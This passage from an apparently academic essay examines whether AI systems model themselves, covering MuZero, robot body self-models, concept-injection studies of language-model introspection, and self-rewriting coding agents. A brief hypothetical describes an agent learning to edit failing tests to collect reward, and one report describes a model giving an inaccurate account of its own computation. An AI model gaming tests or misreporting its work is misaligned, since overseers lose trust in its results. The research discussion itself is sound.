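where Q is the average outcome found so far for that move, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is about 1.25. Suppose N is 100, and two moves have the same Q and nine tries each. If p is 0.6 for one and 0.05 for the other, their bonuses are 0.75 and 0.06, so the search continues with the move that MuZero would usually choose.

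MuZero's p is sometimes wrong about the policy, which supports treating it as a self-model and not only as a first draft of the decision. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Throughout training, the whole system did substantially better than p alone, so p was an imperfect prediction of what the system would do. Still, p can replace the full search in choosing moves. With the search cut to a single simulation, MuZero takes its moves straight from p, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it still played Atari games well.

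Jinke He and colleagues also tested the rest of the model by comparing the reward it predicted for a series of actions with the actual reward from the environment. The errors grew as the tested policy moved further from the policy that had collected the training data. This limits how much MuZero can improve by planning, because a much better policy would take it into situations where the model is unreliable. MuZero's prediction of its own actions reduces the damage by directing the search towards its usual moves, for which the model is more accurate.

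### Genie and the controlled character

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it. It predicts each new frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action. The controlled character may be only a moving viewpoint. Hafner and colleagues point out that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so they couldn't compare it with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft.

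Google DeepMind also ran its game-playing agent SIMA in worlds generated by Genie 3, which received only SIMA's movements, not its goals. Project Genie, a public prototype that followed in January 2026, lets users describe a character and choose whether it walks, flies or drives. The character appears on screen, but the user still decides where it goes.

Most of the limits Google DeepMind listed when it launched Genie 3 concern agents. A character can perform only a narrow range of actions. Users can type instructions that change the world, such as making it rain, but the character doesn't necessarily cause these changes. The model has trouble simulating interactions between several independent agents. Sessions also last only a few minutes.

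A robot that planned its movements in such a simulator would get a body model only if the simulator had learned about that particular body and its commands. Hafner and colleagues trained a simulator this way on a small scale, using recordings of a robot to train Dreamer 4's world model. A person could then steer the simulated robot to pick up objects or flip over a bowl.

Realistic pictures are weak evidence that a model has learned what actions do. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou, 2026) describes counterfactual collapse, in which a model predicts plausible futures but doesn't distinguish actions that have different consequences. For example, it might show a convincing kitchen whether a gripper closes around a cup or just beside it. Zhou blames training that rewards visual similarity, since the two scenes look almost the same.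 Across five kinds of model, a measure of how well each one separated the results of different actions correlated with planning success at 0.94 or higher. Five is a small sample, but the result suggests that simulators should be tested separately on whether they distinguish the effects of different actions.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

Some robots are designed to model their own bodies. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson introduced the best-known early example in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). Their four-legged robot started with a list of its parts but no information about how they fitted together. It made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then produced 15 candidate models of the body that might explain the reading, and chose a next movement for which the candidates predicted different results. After 16 rounds, the robot used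 the best candidate to work out how to walk.

The researchers then removed part of one leg, damage that nobody had programmed a response to. The robot's tilt no longer matched the model's predictions, so the program revised the model and used it to find a different gait.

Bongard and his co-authors had to specify in advance that a body model would be an arrangement of rigid parts and joints. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced that format with a neural network, which learned the shape and movement of a robot arm from a short video of the arm moving, without a description of its geometry. The robot could then plan movements by simulating itself. It also used the model to detect damage, and recovered by learning its new shape from more video. Chen and colleagues continued this line of work with a humanoid that planned a path for its arm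 through a hole in a board.

All these models predict where the body will be after a given command, and unlike hand-entered geometry, they can change when the body does. But they don't cover how the command is chosen. If a robot's legs were intact but the network that chooses its commands were damaged, the robot might walk in circles while its legs still responded to every command as the body model predicted. The method that found a missing leg would not detect this damage, because it relies on a mismatch between prediction and result.

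### A policy mixed into the world

A world model can also contain the policy without having a separate output for it. The hidden-bit example from Baltieri and colleagues shows how. In it, one action resets the bit by a coin toss and the other leaves it unchanged. Suppose each noisy reading of the bit is right nine times in ten.

After a reset and a reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 90%. If the agent holds and reads another 1, the probability rises to 98.8%, then to 99.9% after a third, and it keeps rising with each further 1. Each value implies a slightly different chance that the next reading will be 1, so the full environment model needs infinitely many states.

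The controller resets, holds once, holds a second time only if the first hold gave a reading of 1, and then resets again. The five states of the joint process are:

| Situation | Next action | Chance that the bit is 1 now | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to reset | Reset | Not recorded | 50% |
| Has reset and read 1 | Hold | 90% | 82% |
| Has reset and read 0 | Hold | 10% | 18% |
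| Has read 1, then 1 after a hold | Hold | 98.8% | 89% |
| Has read 0, then 1 after a hold | Hold | 50% | 50% |

Each row combines a fact about the controller with a fact about the bit. The first row shows the policy's influence most clearly. At that point the earlier readings still contain evidence about the bit, but the compact model has discarded it because this controller always resets the bit next, which makes the old value irrelevant. A controller that held the bit instead would need that evidence. The model thus encodes the controller's habit of resetting in what it leaves out about the world, rather than in a separate component.

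Baltieri and colleagues' theorems make the relationship exact. They call an action supported if the agent has some chance of taking it, given the history so far. A support-restricted environment model predicts observations after supported actions and returns a failure symbol for all others. The joint model completely determines this restricted model. Every ordinary state of the restricted model corresponds to one or more joint states, so it can have at most one more state than the joint model, for failures. In the example it has six. The predictions come from a division, carried out separately for each state:

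P(observation | action) = P(action and observation) / P(action).

For the two-room robot A, the chance of crossing and reading "dark" was 0.72 and the chance of crossing was 0.8, so the chance of reading "dark" after crossing is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. For a robot that never crosses, the same calculation gives 0/0. Its experience contains no crossings, so a model can reproduce that experience perfectly without determining what the robot would read after crossing. A matching result holds for the agent model, restricted to observations the environment can produce.

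The contrast between five states and infinitely many holds only if the controller never departs from its routine. If it chose at random even once in a million steps, every sequence of actions would have some chance of occurring. The restricted model would then match the full one, and by the theorem the joint model would need infinitely many states too. DreamerV3's training rewards the actor for staying somewhat random, so its experience wouldn't be restricted in this strict sense. The theorems also concern the smallest models that predict perfectly, and Baltieri and colleagues leave the analysis of trained networks to future work.

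Trained networks may show a milder version of the effect, because they fit common situations better than rare ones. The best evidence is the finding by He and colleagues that MuZero's model is less accurate for unfamiliar policies. Another possible case is Oasis, a learned model of Minecraft. After the player placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of the game's mechanics. We would also expect this error from a network that had learned that people who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, and so predicted the structure as if the game's rules produced it.

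Hafner and colleagues took a precaution against a similar problem. In the second stage of Dreamer 4's training, half the data was recordings in which the player completed one of the tasks, but they didn't train the video predictions on that half, "to avoid optimistic generations". A model that learned mainly from successful players could predict success whatever the agent did. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) criticizes most world models for learning only from the actions that someone took, and adds simulated alternatives during training.

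### Bad decisions and bad luck

An agent could in principle use a world model to learn about its own decisions by working out what would have happened if it had acted differently. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on what actually happened isn't enough for this, even with unlimited data. Such a model predicts what usually follows an action, but the outcome of a particular attempt also depends on luck.

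The paper's remedy is to start from the real outcome and add the difference between the model's predictions for the alternative action and the action taken. Suppose the model predicts that a robot's push will slide a cup 10 centimetres, but the table is wet and the cup slides 12. If the model predicts 6 centimetres for a gentler push, the estimate for that push on the same wet table is 12 + 6 − 10 = 8 centimetres. In four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation in outcomes that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It can fail where outcomes change abruptly, as when a slightly harder push sends the cup over the edge.

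The robot can then judge whether a bad result came from a bad choice. This self-knowledge is useful and requires no model of the policy, but it doesn't show why the robot chose that push or whether it would choose it again.

### The network and its learning

The models differ in which part of the agent they include:

| Model | What it predicts | From what | Part of the agent included |
|---|---|---|---|
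| Dreamer's world model | Sensor readings and rewards | Past readings and actions | Body and effects of actions |
| Dreamer's critic | Total future reward | Current state | Policy, blended with the environment |
| MuZero's network | Rewards, outcomes and its own next move | Past observations and hypothetical moves | Policy, as a separate output |
| Genie 3 | Next frame | Earlier frames and the user's actions | Viewpoint or visible character |
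| Robot body models | Position or movement of the body | Motor commands | Body |
| Compact joint model | Actions and observations | History | Policy, mixed with the environment |

This fits the several-gaps position better than either alternative. Learning often restores the body and the effects of actions to the model, and sometimes the policy. Models also haven't steadily come to include more of the policy, since MuZero predicted its own moves in 2019 and Dreamer 4's designers excluded the policy from the world model in 2025.

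None of these models is trained to predict anything about the network that computes it, such as its size or what its weights do, and none represents how training changes the agent. The training software keeps some record of those changes. DreamerV3's software stores a running average of the critic's weights to keep learning stable, and Dreamer 4's keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before imagination training so that the new policy doesn't move too far from it. One version of MuZero repeats its searches on old games with the latest weights. These records help the training algorithm, but the agent can't access them as facts about itself when it acts.

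The highest of Chu and colleagues' three levels of world model is the "Evolver", which revises its own model when its predictions fail. It would need to track where its model goes wrong, which would be knowledge about part of itself. The 2006 robot did something similar for its legs, because its body model made predictions that the tilt sensors could contradict. To do the same for its network, an agent would need to predict something about its own weights or learning and check the prediction.

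## Whether language models can report their own internal states

A robot can check a model of its body against its tilt sensors. A language model has no such sensor for its own network, but it can answer questions about itself. Because it learned from text in which people describe their thoughts, it can write "I'm not sure about this" whether or not anything inside it corresponds to doubt, and conversation alone can't show which is the case.

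Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on its internal state or only on the text by changing the state, leaving the text alone, and checking whether the answer changes. Psychologists can't do this with people because, as Ferrara points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an experimenter can't set a particular representation in someone's head and then ask about it, and has to work through what the person sees or hears.

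### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as it processes text. To inject the concept "bread", the experimenter:

1. gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before it replies, then subtracts the average activations for many other words, which leaves a pattern v that represents bread;
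2. tells the model, in a new conversation, that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half the trials;
3. replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αv while the model reads the question and answers it, where α is the strength of the injection;
4. asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The word "bread" appears nowhere in the new conversation. Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the answer is coherent, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the word. In one trial that failed the last condition, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then remarked that this was odd. It had detected the injection by reading its own output, which anyone else could also read.

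Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and with very strong ones the concept dominated the answer. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injection even though the concept affected its answer. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

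To check whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injections didn't produce more yeses. Explaining the experiment to the model did affect its answers. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 answers out of 50 suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

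Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the most capable models in the study and did best. Among the other seven models, the more capable ones didn't reliably do better. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, often reported an injection when there was none and did no better than chance overall.

Another experiment tested whether a model uses its internal states when it isn't asked to introspect. Lindsey showed the model an unrelated sentence, inserted a random word such as "bread" as its reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, had less effect. The model evidently checked a record of what it had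 been about to say, and the injection could falsify that record.

Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and gives several reasons for caution. Models never encounter injections in ordinary use, the study used few prompts, and the Claude models differ in too many ways to determine why their scores differ. Models also add details that nobody can check, such as how an injected thought feels. The experiment also does not prove that a model forms a representation of its own state before reporting it, although Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires one.

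### How a model notices an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open model. By default, some features (recognisable patterns in the activations), which they call gates, push the model towards answering "No". Hundreds of thousands of earlier features each respond weakly when the activations move in a particular direction. If enough of them respond, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "Yes".

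To test this, the researchers reset the gates during an injection to the values they have without one, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model reported injections that hadn't happened up to 25% of the time. The model's reports of injections, both true and false, therefore depend heavily on the gates.

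Macar and colleagues also studied when the ability appears, using published versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage of its training. The base version and the version trained to imitate good answers both reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were. The first version to tell the difference came after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. When Macar and colleagues ran this kind of training themselves, the ability largely disappeared if they shuffled which answer counted as better, but it did not depend on any particular subject matter.

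Preference training wasn't designed to teach models to notice injections, but something about learning to prefer one answer to another produced a mechanism that responds to the network's own state. This supports the argument that the gap is closing.

A detection signal can also be present inside a model without showing up in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during only the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The model could therefore detect the concept only from what it had stored about the earlier text. By default, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But the probability estimated from each layer's internal state approached 100% a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply.

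A document explaining how a model could access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% after an injection, with 0.8% false positives. The same document cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where 50% is chance. Because a prompt can change results this much, a detection rate from a single prompt is weak evidence of what a model can do.

### Whether the model knows what it noticed

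A model may detect an injected concept without being able to name it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple".

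If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is, and that they guess correctly because the injection makes them inclined to talk about the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When choosing from a list of nine concepts, the model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". The researchers accept that this may show only that traces of the injected concept persisted, not that the model recognised them as injected.

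Lederman and Mahowald also asked absurd questions during injections. At one of the settings where detection worked best, 29% of Qwen's coherent answers were yes when it was asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% were yes when it was asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. At the best layers, it reported an injection into itself more often than it agreed to any of these other claims, so a tendency to agree explains only part of the effect.

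The most damaging result for strong claims about introspection comes from Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. Lindsey's trials either contained an injection or were normal, so a model could succeed by noticing anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these as injections. They still couldn't tell the two apart when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. (Claude wasn't available for this experiment, because only Anthropic can alter its activations.)

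Singh and colleagues also re-examined a different kind of test, in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers derived the labels from random categories, so that the words did not help predict them, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

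Real introspection has been compared to reflection in programming languages, which 3-Lisp was built to support and which requires a description of the program's own state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large would pass many detection tests without describing the model's state. A signal that responds the same way to a strange prompt and to an altered network is therefore a weak candidate for a self-model. It indicates that something is wrong, but not whether the problem is in the conversation or in the model.

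### Training models to explain themselves

If models rarely describe their states well, developers could train them to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They took features from its activations and used existing analysis tools to describe what each one responds to. For example, a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might get the description "city names". They then trained several models to produce the description when given the feature's pattern as part of their input.

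The first column of scores shows how closely the descriptions matched the reference descriptions for features the models hadn't seen in training. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations, rather than single features, predicted where the pattern would be active. Both are out of 100.

| Model explaining Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
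| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model explained its own internals better than a larger or an unrelated model could explain them, especially for whole activations. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer lacks. They found a similar advantage when models predicted how changes to their activations or input would affect an answer. But the previous version of Llama described the model's features just as well. The advantage seems to come from having internal patterns similar to those of the model being explained, and a model's own patterns are the closest match.

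The set-up also helps the model a lot. Researchers select a pattern of activations inside the network and give it to the model as input. The copy of the model that explains the pattern has also had extra training, while the network it explains is unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to interpret its own activations, but not that it can find them unaided while doing something else.

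### What stays out of reach of words

A model's reports about its internal states might be patchy because it can describe only some of them. In *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues reported finding a set of representations that a language model can put into words. The title refers to a theory of the human mind in which most processing happens in separate systems, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace they share.

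If only some of a network's representations can be put into words, the others can still shape an answer, but the model can't describe them when asked how it reached that answer. Instead, it will most likely give the explanation people usually give. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

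The explanation describes a correct way to do the sum, but not the way the network did it. This is because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add by whatever method produced the right number, and nothing in training required the two to match. Lindsey cites misdescribed calculations as a case where self-reports fail the most basic requirement, accuracy.

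Training may expand what a model can describe, since Li and colleagues used it to greatly improve Llama's descriptions of single features. To correct a model's account of how it adds numbers with such training, developers would first have to trace the addition themselves. They would have to do the same for every other method they wanted the model to describe truthfully.

### Trained denials

Developers also influence self-reports directly by training assistants in how to talk about themselves. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) tried to measure the effect in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then completed a survey about what the writing had been like. Models denied having preferences at the start of 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences in the survey in 18.0%.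 Kimi-K2.5 denied preferences in 2.5% of its conversations but experiences in all of them.

DeTure, an independent researcher who credits Claude as a co-author, argues that developers have trained these models to misrepresent themselves, and that people should therefore distrust the models' other self-reports. The large differences between models suggest that training affects the answers, but they don't show which answers are false. A model that has no experiences and truthfully says so gets a bad score on this benchmark. The survey's introduction, which cites research on introspection, may also encourage models to claim experiences.

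The same objection applies to positive reports. Macar and colleagues trained a single small addition to Gemma's activations, using answers that said "Yes, I detect an injected thought" after an injection and "No" otherwise. Gemma's detection of concepts left out of that training rose by about 75 percentage points. If developers can change the answers this easily in either direction, then neither "I have no inner states" nor "I notice a strange thought" is good evidence by itself.

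Injection tests largely avoid this problem because they compare a model's answers with and without an injection. A model trained to deny everything, or to claim a rich inner life, gives the same answer both times, so the difference is zero. Only a model whose answer depends on its state can do better. The training that Macar and colleagues used didn't produce false alarms, so it made the model better at telling whether there was an injection, as well as more likely to answer yes.

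Training a model to deny an ability can hide that ability in tests. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, its detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. If half the trials contain an injection, knowing whether one occurred is one bit of information. The original model's yes-or-no answer provides about 0.06 bits and the altered model's about 0.28, so the answers became more informative but still leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The comparison can't settle whether a model has experiences, because experimenters can control the injection but have no similar control over experience.

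### How far the reports reach into the implementation

An injection changes a model's internal state but not its implementation, so detecting injections doesn't show that a model has information about how it is built. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, when they had altered its activations as before. The model was about as accurate as when they described the method correctly. Whatever signal it used apparently didn't distinguish a change to its weights from a temporary change to its activations.

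The answer "Yes, I detect a thought about bread" does not mention the gates and earlier features that produced it, which researchers found by intervening in the network thousands of times. Developers could in principle trace such facts and train the model to state them, but the model would then be repeating what people had found out about it.

Language models may already report on their own internals when they call themselves transformers, the type of network that most of them use. But Lindsey points out that training may have taught them to say so. A network with a different architecture that had learned to say the same thing would be wrong.

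## What agents learn by reading and rewriting their own code

Part of every agent is ordinary program code, which language models read well. An agent that opens its own files can learn facts about its implementation that weren't in its training data and that it couldn't discover by introspection. Researchers had this idea long before language models could program, but they imagined systems that would understand all of their own code.

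### Seed AI and the Gödel machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a program that becomes more intelligent by repeatedly rewriting its own source code. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that the program can start out primitive because it can use whatever intelligence it has to build more. But it has to understand its own design. If it doesn't know what its memory module does, it has no reason to expect a rewritten module to work better.

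Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Its starting program has two parts. One deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs. The search uses axioms that describe the hardware, the entire starting program, the environment and the machine's utility function, which can count both reward and computing time. One axiom might state that the pointer to the current instruction moves forward by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. The machine looks for a replacement program and a proof that

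utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search.

When it finds both, it runs the replacement, which can overwrite the whole original program, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side covers every better program that the machine might find later, so the machine won't accept a small improvement if waiting would be worth more. It doesn't need to calculate either utility to prove that switching is better. For example, it may be able to prove this if a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install.

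A Gödel machine starts with a full description of its own implementation, but it can't observe everything about itself. For example, reading the instruction pointer takes several instructions, each of which moves the pointer, although the machine can sometimes deduce the pointer's value by analysing its code. The machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove is useful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that it will never be able to prove some true statements.

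Modern agents cannot prove in advance that a change to their own code will help. A new testing tool might help one language model and hinder another, and nobody can tell from the code which it will do.

### How current agents rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent, made up of a Python code repository and a language model with frozen weights. It could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeated four steps 80 times:

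1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code.

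In the first step, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working offspring).

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no offspring gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. New agents don't have to beat their parents to stay in the archive. In the lineage that led to the best agent, two offspring scored lower than their parents. Along the way, the agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single piece of text, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best.

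Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, left more of the work to the agent. The best agent so far studies the archive of earlier versions and their results, decides what to improve, and edits its own codebase. To choose the best agent, the system calculates

0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

and halves the result when the agent runs out of time. An agent that solves half its tasks at $2 and 120 seconds each gets 0.60. One that solves 60% at $5 and 240 seconds each gets only 0.475.

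The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the step that decides what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step part of the editable program. The starting agent receives the location of the code repository, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, and may change any of the code. That agent's descendants added a lasting memory and a record of how each version had performed. These are explicit self-representations, much like the ones engineers used to write, but written by the agents. This supports the argument that the gap is closing, at least for whole agent systems.

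Editing the improvement procedure seemed to help. On a test of predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the median score was 71% when the procedure could be edited and 0% when it stayed fixed. Part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the starting agent didn't do. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, which wasn't statistically significantly different from 71%. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results don't show self-improvement speeding itself up.

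The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, chooses which agent to edit based on how well each agent's descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of this method but gives the editing agent more evidence. Earlier systems typically based each edit on one failed task, and the failure might have had causes peculiar to that task. The new system can also compare one agent's records on two tasks, or records on the same task from two agents in different branches of the archive.

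Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the harness, one of which is broken. After one failure, an agent that picks a part to repair at random is right one time in ten. If the same defect causes a second failure, on a task that uses only three of those parts, the agent can pick from those three and is right one time in three. Liu and colleagues proved, in a simplified model, that comparing failures in this way makes a successful repair more likely, provided that the comparison does point to a shared defect.

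| System | Information used for an edit | How the system selects versions | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code and the log of a failed task | Keeps all that can still edit code, then favours high scores and few offspring | SWE-bench Verified: 20.0% to 50.0% |
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | Code and results of earlier versions | The best by score, cost and time makes the next edit | SWE-bench Verified: 17% to 53% |
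| Hyperagents | Code, including the improvement procedure, and earlier results | Favours high scores and few offspring | Polyglot: 8.4% to 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Code and up to two task records | Favours versions whose descendants do well | SWE-bench Verified: 68.3% to 78.3%; Polyglot: 50.8% to 93.2% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The rows aren't comparable, because the systems used different language models and sets of tasks. Some of the task sets were also small. On the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, the newer Mendel Gödel Machine solved only three more than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which reached 73.3%. Liu and colleagues add that the models may have seen some of the public test material during training.

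The lead was larger on Polyglot, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. Both systems could read their own code, so the additional gain most likely came from better use of the records. The score fell from 93.2% to 79.7% without comparisons across an agent's own tasks, and to 74.6% without comparisons between agents. An agent's record evidently contains useful information about its weaknesses that it doesn't get from its code, and it finds some of that information only by comparing itself with another agent.

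### The harness, the training code and the weights

In all four systems, the agents edited the harness but not the language model's weights. An agent's "own code" could also mean the training code that developers used to produce those weights.

Reading the harness gives an agent exact facts, such as what its search tool does when there are too many results. The harness can be short enough for a model to read in one go, and Zhang and colleagues included the coding agent's code in the prompt for o1. This may not last. They warn that repeated self-modification could make the logic increasingly complex and hard for people to understand.

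An agent that fully understood its harness would still not know what its network contributes. When Zhang and colleagues put other language models into the harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine had developed for SWE-bench, o3-mini's score rose from 23.0% with the original harness to 33.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. The same code changes produced a gain about four times as large for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for o3-mini, and an agent could not have predicted from the code alone which gain to expect.

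A second experiment by Robeyns and colleagues shows how this can mislead an agent. They tested the agent on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and gave it a helper that ran on o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. Self-editing barely improved the results. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the starting agent averaged 76%. The agent added reasoning steps to its harness, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect these interrupted reasoning that o3-mini already did well. The agent could read its whole harness, but the harness didn't describe the strengths of the network inside it.

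The training code specifies the network's architecture, its training data and the behaviour that developers rewarded. From it, an agent could learn exact facts about its design, such as its number of layers, and form hypotheses about its habits. For example, if the code gives a reward whenever all tests pass and doesn't check whether the network has changed them, the agent has reason to suspect that it edits failing tests. But because the code describes only how training worked, the agent would need to examine its behaviour to find out whether training produced the habit.

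Experimenting with training code also costs more than experimenting with a harness, because an agent has to train a network to test a change. Zhang and colleagues estimated that testing one version of their agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350. Their design allows agents to rewrite training code in principle, but they left this for future work because of the computation it needs.

AI companies already use their models to help write training code, but this work doesn't necessarily teach a model about itself. If the code is for the model's successor, it describes the successor, so the model could learn a lot about how its developers build such systems and still have to guess which parts also applied to its own training. The developers could remove this uncertainty by giving it the code and records from its own training.

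A network's weights are a little like a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can barely read. Unlike most compiled programs, though, they have no source code that explains them, because the training code describes only the process that found them. A Gödel machine could in principle include a network's weights in its starting program and have an axiom for every bit, yet still fail to prove anything useful about what the network would do.

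An agent might learn more by experimenting on its weights than by reading them. Macar and colleagues changed Gemma's activations and observed the effects to find the gates behind its reports of injected thoughts. In principle, a coding agent with a copy of its own weights could write and run similar experiments on itself, but none of the four self-editing systems did.

### Whether the agent knows that the code is its own

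The main objection to counting code-reading as self-knowledge is that an agent may read its own code the way an engineer reads a spacecraft's control software, learning about the spacecraft rather than herself. Knowledge of the program becomes self-knowledge only if the agent knows that the program is its own and uses that fact.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is open to this objection at every step. The prompt for o1 refers to "the coding agent" and asks o1 to propose a change as a GitHub issue, a standard request for a software change that any software engineer could carry out. The parent agent then receives the request as a programming task. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the harness, but a different network, o3-mini, ran it in the tests. The procedure could work just as well if none of the models ever represented the code as its own.

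In a comparison run, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every edit, so that the improved agents never edited themselves. The best score on SWE-bench still rose from 20.0% to 39.0%. This was

(39.0 − 20.0) / (50.0 − 20.0) = 63%

of the gain from full self-editing. The rest doesn't have to come from self-knowledge either, because improved agents are better programmers and would presumably also be better at editing someone else's code.

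The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes changing code from self-evolution, which requires a lasting change in how the agent handles later tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this criterion. However, the criterion concerns the effects of an edit, so an agent can meet it without recognising that the code is its own.

Smith's 3-Lisp programs met a stricter requirement, since they could change their own execution and continue from the changed version. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent edits a copy, and only its offspring run with the change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes two systems that are closer to 3-Lisp. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program while running, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a software problem. If one of these agents breaks a tool, it has to repair it or finish the job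 with the broken tool. Recognising the code as its own is therefore more useful to the agent, although it could still notice that a tool had stopped working without representing the tool as its own.

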